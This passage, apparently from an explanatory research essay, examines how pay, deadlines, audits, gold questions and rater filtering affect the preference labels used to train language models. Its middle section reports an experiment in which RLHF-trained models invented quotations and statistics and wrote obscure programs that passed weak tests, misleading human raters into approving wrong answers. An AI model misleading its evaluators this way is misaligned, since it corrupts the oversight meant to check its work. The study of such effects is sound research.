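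AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87% of survey respondents regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. "Regularly" may be too strong, because the 87% appears to include everyone except the 13% who answered "never". Even so, 46% said it happened several times a week or more.

### Pay, suspensions and raters who give up

Anonymous Bard contractors reported earning as little as $14 an hour in 2023. In the 2025 survey, Kirn Gill II, using his own name, also reported $14 an hour for work in Missouri that included comparing two sets of search results. The survey's median was $15 an hour, with medians of $14.60 for part-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors. According to Futurism, contractors for the specialist platform Mercor said in November 2025 that it had dropped them and then offered them another project at a much lower hourly rate.

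Raters can also lose access to work. In the union survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those had received no pay while suspended. By the effort model's reasoning, such a large penalty encourages raters to check their answers only if a wrong label makes suspension more likely. A rater who believes that working slowly or disagreeing with a reviewer is more likely to lead to suspension will try to avoid those instead.

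One Telus worker said the company graded workers each week on quality-control tasks but did not train them for the more complicated work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to reach 97% accuracy using written guidance that did not cover the range of answers they saw. Like audits that compare raters with the majority, such a target rewards raters for checking responses only if the answers used to measure accuracy are correct.

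Some raters have a chatbot do their work. In September 2026, Cox reported that internal documents forbid contractors on OpenAI projects to use AI. Anonymous contractors said that colleagues had lost work for using it. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts ban using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches doing so.

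A contractor who uses a chatbot only to word a critique still chooses the answer, but if the chatbot chooses, the label records the chatbot's preference as if it were the contractor's. Contractors who consult the same model are also likely to repeat its mistakes. To detect chatbot use, reviewers look for repetitive words, unusual punctuation and very fast work, though on a project with tight deadlines a fast rater may only be meeting the target.

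Another anonymous contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. They wanted to sabotage the models but doubted it made much difference among hundreds of raters. If such raters are rare, the effect is indeed small. If 80% of ordinary labels favour the better answer, having 5% of raters choose at random lowers the share to 78.5%, and having them always choose the worse answer lowers it to 76%. Neither habit by itself makes the reward model favour length.

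### Do these ratings reach the models?

Google has twice played down the effect of its raters' judgments. In 2023 it said that such ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models", and in 2024 it told Engadget that they help to measure how well its systems work. A biased measurement can still matter, because a developer may use it to choose which version of a model to release. Ratings can also influence training indirectly. According to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, WIRED described internal documents in September 2025 suggesting that GlobalLogic was using human raters to train a system that would rate answers automatically. If that system scored answers during training, it could pass on the raters' habits.

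The documents and testimony show that some raters have worked with deadlines of a few minutes, no pay for time beyond them, and instructions that limit fact-checking. But they don't show how many of the resulting labels were wrong, since even a rater who admits guessing may have guessed correctly, or whether the same people would have chosen differently with more time. Measuring the effect of a deadline requires giving comparable raters the same answers under different time limits.

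## Experiments with limited time and records of reading

Wen and colleagues gave all raters on a task the same time limit and compared versions of the model from before and after RLHF. Other researchers have compared readers under different time limits, or recorded what raters read before they chose.

### Wrong answers before and after training

The first task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. A rater who could see the passage then had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic puzzles from a set called APPS. Raters had ten minutes per program and could run it on their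 own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the puzzle, 34 on average.

The researchers hired 45 Upwork freelancers for the questions and kept 35 after a training phase. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programs, they kept 10 of 20 students after removing those who submitted ChatGPT-style verdicts or wrote careless tests. A right verdict on a question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. On a program, a fully confident rater earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. In the effort model's terms, the researchers audited every item, so these raters had more reason to check than most people who label answers for a living.

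Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with its own reward model. One reward model learned from people who judged arguments of this kind without a time limit. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. Raters judged 250 questions or problems per task. They did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

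| Source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgments without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

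Approval, the share of outputs that raters judged correct, rose in all three cases, while the share that was actually correct barely changed. In the first case, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of individual raters in the three cases, so the increase did not come from just a few gullible people.

The figures suggest that raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than simply more willing to accept anything. Accepting an extra wrong answer raises both approval and error, while accepting an extra right answer raises approval and lowers error. If correctness did not change at all, the two rises in each row therefore give the change in accepted answers of each kind. For programs, accepted wrong programs grew by about 14 points as a share of all programs judged, and accepted right programs did not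 grow at all. In the first row, accepted wrong answers grew by about 11 points and accepted right answers fell by about 5.

### How the wrong answers changed

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence. Raters often noticed when the untrained model used an irrelevant quotation or switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model defended one option throughout, and its invented evidence supported that option. One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals. The untrained model defended the wrong option in general terms, while the trained model opened with what looked like quotations, containing many figures for the economic benefit to Britain, the United States and Australia. The rater agreed with the trained model and gave the statistics as a reason.

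The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.1% of the official tests, and the rater found its fault by reading it. The program written after training passed only 32.6%, but the rater could not follow it and accepted it after it passed the three tests the rater had written.

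Quotations and figures are surface cues, but the programs were a different problem because raters did check them, using tests that were too easy. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs, and the training rewarded programs for passing similar tests. Paying the students to check would not have fixed this unless it also led them to write harder tests.

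Wen and colleagues describe these patterns from raters' comments and individual cases. They did not show the same wrong argument to some raters with its quotations and to others without them, so their experiment does not measure a cue effect for quotations or any other feature.

### What this says about time

The raters seem to have been short of time. On the questions they used the full three minutes, both before and after training. On the programs they averaged 540 seconds before training and 558 after, out of a possible 600. Wen and colleagues did not test a longer limit, so their results cannot show how many more wrong answers a rater would have caught in half an hour. The number probably depends on the kind of fault, since a rater can search the passage for an invented quotation in seconds but may have to read the whole story to find a subtle fallacy about why a character acted as he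 did.

A time limit could also do harm earlier, when raters produce the labels that the reward model learns from. In the first two rows of the table, the false positive rate rose by 24.1 points with the reward model built on untimed judgments and by 23.5 points with the one built on Chatbot Arena votes, where the researchers think users often spend about a minute. This kind of failure can therefore occur without rushed labels. Rushing may still be harmful, but this comparison can't settle that because the two sets of labels also differed in size, subject and whether people judged one answer or compared two.

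A sceptic could reply that the training exploited the reward model and not the raters. No person judged the model's outputs during training, and a reward model can have faults that its raters do not share. The paper's summary of its training data gives this reply some support, because it lists the question, the options, the answer and the argument as the input to the first reward model but does not mention the passage. If that list is complete, the reward model could not have told an invented quotation from a real one, even if every person who supplied its labels could. The list may omit the passage for brevity, though, since the paper also describes arguments that pick real fragments from the passage. In the programming task, the reward did not come from labels.

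The reply is right about what the training optimised, but the raters in the experiment were real people with the passage in front of them, and they accepted the same outputs. They therefore shared whatever weakness the training found in the reward. In the programming task, the researchers had designed the reward to share raters' weaknesses. It was based on two tests and correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between actual correctness and raters' verdicts (0.49).

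Wen and colleagues also trained the models again, this time rewarding only answers that were actually correct, and collected verdicts on 160 of the questions and problems in each task. Correctness improved and the false positive rate rose far less, which points to the reward, rather than reinforcement learning by itself, as the cause of the main result. For people who collect labels, this means that careful labels are useful only if the reward model has the information it needs to learn what the careful raters saw.

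Rewarding correctness had a drawback too, because the arguments it produced for the reading questions were generally unconvincing and raters often marked themselves as unsure. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a similar tension in school mathematics between how well a model solves problems and how easily people can judge its solutions, and proposes a training method to reduce it. Wen and colleagues' two models are old and small (7 billion parameters each), so the rates in the table may not apply to current systems.

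### Readers with and without a deadline

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) compared timed with untimed reading. It recruited 45 crowdworkers who had passed a reading test and used them for both conditions. In the timed condition, a reader first saw the question and its four options, then had 45 seconds to find the answer, with the passage hidden for the last five seconds. In the untimed condition, a reader read the whole passage and then answered 20 questions about it.

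Timed readers chose the right option 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Untimed readers agreed with the official answer 91.2% of the time, but this figure is partly circular because the official answer was the majority view of those readers and the question's author. In a cleaner check, three new readers whose answers had not helped set the official ones answered each of 367 of the questions, and their majority answer was right on 93.5% of them.

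Pang and colleagues designed the questions to produce this large gap of about 43 points. They paid question writers a bonus for each question that most timed readers got wrong and that untimed readers found clear. Ordinary questions would show a smaller gap. Timed readers also improved with experience, from 39.5% right in the first round to 58.4% in the last with the same 45 seconds, probably because they had found better ways to search. Raters who have done a task for weeks may therefore be able to work to a deadline that forces new raters to guess.

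Pang and colleagues' untimed readers took 50 to 60 minutes to read a passage and answer its 20 questions, or two and a half to three minutes per question. Wen and colleagues' raters also had three minutes per question, but they received questions at random and so would usually have had a new passage each time, while Pang and colleagues' readers could use one careful reading for all 20. A developer who grouped tasks by source document could therefore give raters time for a proper check without raising the average time per label.

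Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) came closer to varying only the time limit in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Their crowdworkers chose between a right and a wrong answer to a QuALITY question while looking at the passage. Some also saw short extracts chosen to support each answer, and others saw the extracts and a written argument for each answer. Everyone had 90 seconds in the main experiment. In a smaller pilot, the researchers tried 60, 90 and 120 seconds because several workers had complained that a minute was too short to read the arguments.

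The extra time made almost no difference. Accuracy rose very slightly between 60 and 90 seconds and was, if anything, a little lower at 120. The researchers take this as a sign that reading time was not what limited their workers, though they concede that 120 seconds may still have been too short. The length of the passages supports that concession. Most were stories of about 5,000 words, which take 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so going from one minute to two adds 250 words, or 5% of the story. Unlimited time helped Pang and colleagues' readers so much because it let them read the whole text, which none of the pilot's time limits allowed.

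Workers in the main experiment did not use all the time they had. Median times ranged from 54 to 69 seconds, depending on what the workers could see, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate. Extracts helped more than time did, since accuracy on the questions with the strongest wrong answers was 68.0% with the passage alone and 73.3% with extracts. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), allowed five minutes per judgment. When judges saw extracts but no arguments and could abstain, 74.8% of judgments were right and about 17% wrong. The researchers had kept only the better half of their judges, so this accuracy may not be due to the longer limit.

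The 90-second experiment also approximates a cue effect for length. Parrish and colleagues compared how often workers chose an option when they could see the argument for it with how often other workers chose it from the passage alone. This comparison removes most of the influence of the option's own appeal. For every ten extra words in the argument, the share choosing that option rose by 1.2 percentage points, although arguments for right answers were not longer on average than arguments for wrong ones. Each additional extract raised the share by 4.2 points. An argument 50 words longer than its rival would gain about 6 points, which is a modest effect. The researchers calculated it only at 90 seconds, so it does not show whether a tighter deadline strengthens the effect of length.

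To test whether time limits make preference raters rely more on length, a researcher could randomly assign raters to different limits and compare how much length affects their choices. At least one limit would have to be long enough for a full check. Limits of ten seconds and two minutes would be enough for the two answers about 221, but a medical question might need a longer limit of half an hour. If the researcher compared only 60 and 120 seconds on the medical question, they could find no difference because neither limit allows a full check, and wrongly conclude that deadlines don't matter.

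### What raters read before they choose

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how raters read while they made preference judgments. They took 1,000 pairs from the "helpful" part of the data that Anthropic's crowdworkers had labelled in 2022. They blurred all the text, so that a rater could read only the words under the mouse pointer, and logged every movement. Each of 300 people on the recruitment site Prolific judged ten pairs, and each pair went to three people. The pay was a flat $3, so nobody earned more by reading to the end.

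Raters paused on about 55% of the words in the responses. Some skipping is normal, because readers usually pass over words like "the" too quickly for the pause to count. Raters rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped more and more towards the end. They also skipped more of the response they rejected (about 22 words on average) than of the one they chose (about 16). The researchers think that raters often make up their minds partway through and then stop reading the response that seems worse.

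That habit matters most for checking correctness when the error comes late. The false proof that 221 is prime goes wrong only in its last sentence, and a rater who formed a good opinion of it after the first few steps would have little reason to look closely at the end. A rater could also underrate a response that opens badly because they never reach the right answer later in it.

In 54% of judgments, raters went back to a section they had left. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of judgments and to the one they rejected in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen response last. This could be a final check for errors, or just a second look at the answer they already liked. A rater testing the choice would have as much reason to re-read the rejected response, in case it was better than it had seemed.

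In the recordings, raters spent roughly 320 to 340 milliseconds per word, or about a minute and a half for an average pair of responses. Using the mouse slowed them down, as some complained. Even allowing for that, the 60-second deadlines that some Google raters reported in 2023 would have been tight for reading such a pair once, without checking anything.

de Langis and colleagues could not say which readers judged correctly, because their pairs had no known right answers. They looked at agreement instead, which was low (a chance-corrected 0.25). Raters who disagreed with each other had read slightly more slowly than those who agreed, and had more often gone back and forth between the two responses. Raters who agreed were more likely to have re-read something. The share of words they read made no difference. The simplest explanation for the slower reading is that close pairs take longer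 and also divide opinion. If so, giving raters more time on those pairs would not necessarily make them agree.

### What a fast label means

A rater who finishes in ten seconds may have seen an obvious difference or may not have bothered to look for one. De Langis and colleagues note the same ambiguity in their measure of how much people read. A low figure can mean that the rater was careless or that one response was clearly worse.

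The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions, makes the problem precise. It assumes that a person collects noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold for one option or the other. Let v be the strength of the evidence for the right answer and a the threshold, which is higher for more cautious people. With the amount of noise fixed at 1, the chance of a right choice and the average time are

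$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The table applies these formulas to four invented cases, with time in arbitrary units.

| Case | v | a | Chance of a right choice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pair, ordinary rater | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Hard pair, careful rater | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| Hard pair, careless rater | 0.5 | 0.71 | 67% | 0.48 |
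| Misleading pair, ordinary rater | −2 | 1 | 2% | 0.48 |

Three of the four labels arrive equally fast but are right 98%, 67% and 2% of the time, so timing alone cannot separate them. In the 2% case, v is negative because a strong surface cue points to the wrong answer. The rater is no more careless than in the 98% case but is almost always wrong. Comparing several raters on the same pair can help identify the 67% case, because a careless rater will be quick on pairs that slow everyone else down. It will not identify the 2% case, because a cue that works on most raters makes them all quick.

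*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer how strong each preference is from response times, on the assumption that people decide faster when they have a strong preference. Because some people are always quicker than others, the method only compares labels from the same rater. It sorts them from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score gaps.

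Suppose a rater made two choices, and the reward model currently puts the chosen answer ahead by s₁ in the faster one and by s₂ in the slower one. The method assigns the observed order the probability

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

If s₁ is 1.7 and s₂ is 0.5, the probability is about 42%. Swapping the two values lowers it to 17%. Training raises this probability, so it pushes the gap for the quick label above the gap for the slow one and keeps both above zero. With a single label, the expression reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

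In simulations, the method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. But Kaufmann and colleagues had generated the response times so that stronger preferences produced faster choices, which is the assumption in question. On MultiPref, a set of real preference labels from 227 crowdworkers, ranking by response time performed poorly. The researchers suggest that the recorded times were hard to interpret because raters also had to give reasons and rate separate qualities of each answer.

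A more basic problem may be that sorting within each rater corrects for people who are always fast, but not for someone who checks some pairs and skims others. If a rater spends four minutes verifying one answer and twenty seconds picking the longer of two others, the method treats the second choice as the stronger preference. The reward model would then learn most from the labels that involved the least checking.

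Ranking by agreement worked better. Kaufmann and colleagues treated a pair as a strong preference when MultiPref's four raters agreed on it. The resulting reward model scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, than one trained the ordinary way. Agreement therefore seems to be a useful sign, on most pairs, that one answer is really better. But raters can also agree because they all prefer longer answers, and the method would then train the reward model to favour the longer answer more strongly.

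## Experiments with pay, audits and filtering of raters

Pay schemes differ in how much raters earn, whether they are paid per item or per hour, and whether their pay depends on being right. Doubling the fee per item changes only the amount.

Most experiments on pay used crowdsourcing tasks with known answers, so researchers could check every response. Preference labels often have no answer key, so a developer who wants to pay for accuracy first has to find a way to measure it.

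### How much, and per what

Mason and Watts (2009) varied how much they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a fee. Workers sorted traffic-camera images into chronological order. Better-paid workers did more of these tasks but were no more accurate. Mason and Watts suggest that the fee on offer anchored workers' idea of what the task was worth, so those who earned more felt no better rewarded. Workers received a fixed amount for each completed task, so the result applies only to the amount of pay and not to bonuses for accuracy, although the Penn Gazette describes the extra money as such a bonus.

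*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews this and other early studies that found no effect of pay on quality. Some of the pay differences may have been too small to matter, and the tasks were fairly easy.

There is less evidence on how paying by the task compares with paying by the hour. Hettiachchi and colleagues expect a fee per task to encourage rushing, which is also what the effort model predicts. Hourly pay with a quota can have the same effect. They mention tools for paying Mechanical Turk workers by the hour, but no comparison of how many errors hourly and per-task workers make.

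### Paying for right answers

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared many incentive schemes on Mechanical Turk. These included a warning that someone would review the answers, an appeal to do the right thing, payment for accuracy and fines for disagreeing with other workers (Horton and Shaw, *Epistemic Crowdsourcing*). Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) reports that social and psychological appeals made no measurable difference. Workers in the control group gave 2.08 correct answers on average, and the two best schemes each added almost half an answer. Those schemes were the fine for disagreement and the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which workers also predict what others will answer.

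Neither of the winning schemes needs an answer key, which makes them attractive for preference labels. But a fine for disagreement encourages accuracy only if the other raters are usually right. In the earlier example, where most raters judge by length, it would penalize the few who check the answers.

The Bayesian Truth Serum could in theory avoid this, because it gives higher scores to answers that are more common than raters predicted. Suppose 20% of raters choose the short, correct answer about 221, but raters on average predict that only 10% will. That answer scores log(0.20/0.10) = 0.69, while the long proof scores log(0.80/0.90) = −0.12. The minority who checked therefore score higher, provided the other raters underestimate how many people will disagree with them.

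Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, ran randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk to test when bonuses for good work help. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, the bonuses improved quality on "effort-responsive" tasks, where workers do better if they spend more time or effort. This fits the effort model, in which a bonus cannot help raters whose accuracy would not improve with checking. Even on tasks where effort helps, a bonus may not be enough. Wen and colleagues' raters lost half their fee for each wrong verdict on a reading question, yet they accepted more wrong answers from the language model after its training than before.

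A badly designed bonus can also make work worse. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw a box around every face in 140 photographs, each containing 1 to 14 faces. The researchers scored each box by how closely it overlapped the correct one, and gave missed faces zero. Workers on a flat fee of 16 cents per photograph, or 44 cents if it had more than seven faces, scored 73.7 out of 100. Workers who earned 4 cents for each face in the photograph scored 69.1. A third group received 4 cents per photograph, plus a later bonus based on how many faces they had labelled correctly. They scored 59.5, although they spent longer on each photograph than the flat-fee group.

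Hettiachchi and colleagues think the workers did not want to put much effort into a task with such a low guaranteed fee. They could also choose how many photographs to do, so the schemes may have kept different kinds of workers.

These experiments measured the quality of the work but not how cues affected ratings, so they do not show whether paying for accuracy makes raters rely less on length.

### Inspecting a sample of labels

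*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company should inspect and pay preference raters. It uses a principal-agent model, which economists apply when an employer cannot see how hard someone works. In the model, the company announces a pay scheme, the rater decides how careful to be, and the company inspects n labels and pays according to the result.

In the model, a rater gives full attention to a fraction η of the pairs. They judge those pairs as a typical attentive rater would and choose at random on the rest. Raising η takes more effort, which the rater weighs against the pay. The company benefits from a high η but cannot observe it.

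One way to estimate η is to have an expert label the same n pairs and count how often the two agree. The chance of agreement on a pair is

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \bar{c} = \text{average of } 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where p is the probability that an attentive rater prefers the first answer and q is the probability that the expert does. Suppose that on every pair, attentive raters and experts favour the same answer 70% of the time. Then c̄ is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is attentive on 80% of pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling these two raters apart with a 5% risk of error either way would take about 10,000 inspected pairs.

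Real datasets contain some clearer pairs, but Liu and colleagues calculate that for three of the four datasets they examined, even the best possible test would require inspecting 100 to 500 labels per rater. A rater might produce 1,000 labels a week. A company that could afford to have experts check several hundred of them could have the experts do the labelling instead.

They propose a self-consistency check instead, in which the company shows n of the pairs to the rater twice and counts how often the two labels match. Coin tosses match half the time, while attentive choices should nearly always match. The chance of a match is

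$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + (1 - \delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

where δ is a small allowance for attentive raters who change their minds. With δ at 0.02, a fully attentive rater matches on 99% of repeated pairs and one who is attentive on 80% of them matches on 89%. About 60 repeated pairs are enough to tell these two apart. The company needs no expert, and raters lose nothing for having different tastes from the expert's.

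The company can then offer a fixed bonus to raters who pass at least k of the n checks, or pay raters in proportion to the share they pass. Liu and colleagues compare both schemes with an ideal one in which the company can see η directly. The company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the fixed bonus and to 1/n with proportional pay. Going from 100 to 400 inspected labels therefore cuts the loss to about 44% of what it was with a fixed bonus, and to 25% with proportional pay.

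The fixed bonus does worse because raters respond to the test. As the company inspects more labels, the test measures η more precisely, and raters can aim closer to the pass mark. They still run some risk of narrowly missing the bonus, and because the model assumes they dislike this risk, the company has to pay them extra to accept it. If raters cared only about their average pay, a suitable scheme could reach the ideal with any number of inspected labels.

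### Gold questions

A company can mix in gold questions, which are items with known answers, instead of repeating pairs. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) that these questions need near-certain answers and should look like ordinary items. If careful raters would split evenly on a pair, a careful rater will score no better on it than one who guesses. Raters who can spot the gold questions can check those and skim everything else.

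The researchers find suitable pairs by scoring both answers with a reward model and keeping the pairs where its predictions are most confident. On most of the six datasets, the model's predictions matched over 90% of the recorded labels in the most confident tenth of pairs. The researchers suggest that experts could then review the selected pairs.

They tested the approach on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Everyone was promised a bonus of half the base payment for getting both gold questions right. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response.

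| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both gold questions right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contain an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Ordinary-looking gold questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones somewhat better, but the gaps differ by only 4.1 points, less than a third of one question per person, so chance could explain the difference. The experiment shows that gold questions can identify careful raters. It doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the results don't establish how well the method predicts accuracy on difficult pairs.

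Gold questions can teach raters as well as test them. In their face-labelling experiment, Hettiachchi and colleagues used visible gold, where workers see the correct answer and their own errors immediately after submitting. Workers who received one gold photograph for every four ordinary ones scored 75.5, compared with 73.7 for those on the flat fee alone. The quality of their work also stayed steady over time, while it declined for workers on the flat fee alone and for those who received all the gold photographs at the start.

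An improved version scored 79.3. It showed workers their running accuracy, paid bonuses for reaching set levels, and gave another gold photograph to anyone who failed one. It blocked workers who failed three in a row if their average was also too low. Some of the gain may therefore come from weaker workers leaving rather than from workers learning. In a separate comparison, bonuses for good work and warnings about poor work produced scores that did not differ significantly (74.7 and 75.5).

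Visible gold questions might help more with preference labels, where raters can misunderstand what "better" means. Raters who received feedback on the pair about 221 would learn that one answer never tested 13 as a divisor, and that the developer values correctness over presentation. But raters can recognise and share visible gold questions, so a project needs many of them.

### What the checks reward

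Both papers by Liu and colleagues model careless raters as choosing at random. A rater who carelessly picks the longer answer every time may easily pass the same checks.

The table below compares three hypothetical raters. The first checks every answer and is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is longer, and makes independent errors. The second always picks the longer answer, and the third tosses a coin. The longer answer is wrong in a quarter of ordinary pairs.

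| Rater | Same label on repeated pairs | Score on gold questions where the right answer is always longer | Score on gold questions where it is longer half the time | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 82% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rater who goes by length scores higher than the rater who checks the answers, both on repeated pairs and on the first set of gold questions. The checker scores higher only on the balanced gold questions. Using the self-consistency formula with δ at 0.02, the company would conclude that the checker is attentive on only about 65% of pairs and that the other rater is fully attentive. A bonus for consistency would then pay more to the rater who makes more mistakes.

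Choosing gold questions with a reward model could leave too few pairs where the better answer is short. If the model has learned to favour length, its predictions will be more confident when the better answer is also longer, so more of those pairs will reach the gold set. It might also rank the wrong proof higher, with high confidence, in the pair about 221. An expert reviewing the selection could correct that error, but would not see the pairs left out.

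Requiring near-certain answers can have a similar effect if "certain" means that most people agree. A developer can check by arithmetic whether 221 is prime, even if four raters in five get it wrong. For factual questions, a developer could instead look for pairs where an expert or a program can establish the answer but a surface cue favours the wrong response.

Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a related finding by Le and colleagues on rating the relevance of search results, where visible gold worked best when its correct labels were evenly distributed. The same principle could be applied to preference labels by making the right answer the longer one in half of the gold questions and the shorter one in the other half. A developer could then also measure how much length affects raters' choices. If a rater gets 80% of gold questions right when the right answer is longer and 40% when it is shorter,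 the difference is 40 points. With 20 questions of each kind, its standard error would be about 14 points. That is too imprecise to judge one person, but averaging over 50 similar raters reduces the error to about 2 points.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers can also filter out raters after collecting the labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined how this affects ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They counted a rater as inconsistent on two similar prompts if the rater's scores differed by at least 15 points.

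This happened in about 36% of the comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. In PRISM, another dataset, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. These results cast doubt on the small δ in the self-consistency model, although scores on a 100-point scale vary more easily than a choice between two answers.

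In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores averaging 13.19 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not just random noise, since noise would not make one group more lenient. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a project could not easily screen out such raters in advance.

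The scale may explain part of the difference. If a severe rater scores almost every prompt close to 100, two of their scores cannot differ by much, so they will look consistent even if they barely read the prompts. The filter would then favour severe raters whether or not they were careful.

PluriHarms has no answer key, so the flipped verdicts do not show that the filter improved the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model. They also note that consistency checks cannot detect a rater who consistently applies a different criterion, such as reading "helpful" as "informative". The checks would also miss a rater who consistently treats "longer" as "better".

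Consistency is one of the few ways to test judgments on which people can reasonably disagree, such as how harmful a prompt is. When a question has a right answer, such as whether 221 is prime, a developer can test directly whether a filter makes the labels more accurate. Suppose six of the invented raters who check and four who always pick the longer answer judge pairs in which the longer answer is wrong. Together, 54% of their labels would be correct. A filter that keeps only raters who give the same label at least 95% of the time when many pairs are repeated would remove the six who check and keep the four who pick the longer answer, so every remaining label would be wrong.

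## Experts and crowdworkers judging the same answers

Researchers have compared experts with crowdworkers on summaries, chatbot answers and translations, and the experts have usually caught more errors. But "expert" can mean a professional translator, a biologist, anyone with a master's degree, or the researchers themselves. Some of these experts had no special knowledge of the subject, so subject knowledge cannot be the only reason experts did better.

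### Mistakes that anyone could find

For *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) screened raters on whether they could tell if a summary of a science-fiction story was faithful to the story. The test highlighted one clause of a summary and asked whether the story supported it. The researchers had made half of the clauses false by negating them or swapping in the wrong name, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Mechanical Turk crowdworkers, all with the site's "Master's" qualification, were right 62% of the time, compared with 90% for Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience.

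Raters had the story in front of them, so they needed patience and reading skill but no outside knowledge. The freelancers also had more reason to try, because they earned at least $15 an hour for the test and doing well led to more work. Nine freelancers applied and six scored the required 85% or better, so the 90% may cover only those who passed.

The groups differed even more in agreement than in accuracy, with a kappa of 0.71 among the freelancers and 0.15 among the crowdworkers. If raters made independent mistakes on equally hard clauses, accuracies of 90% and 62% would produce kappas of about 0.64 and 0.06. Both groups agreed more than that, perhaps because some clauses were easy for everyone or led several raters to make the same mistake.

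For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some versions were correct, some had deliberate factual errors, either minor or major, and some had deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. The researchers edited answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed the request.

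On Mechanical Turk, 377 crowdworkers judged 5,280 comparisons, which covered every pair of versions in both orders. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries followed the same instructions to judge 200 of these comparisons. Raters chose the better answer or declared a tie. In a second round, they said separately which answer was more accurate, which was more helpful and which had better language.

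Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two answers have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

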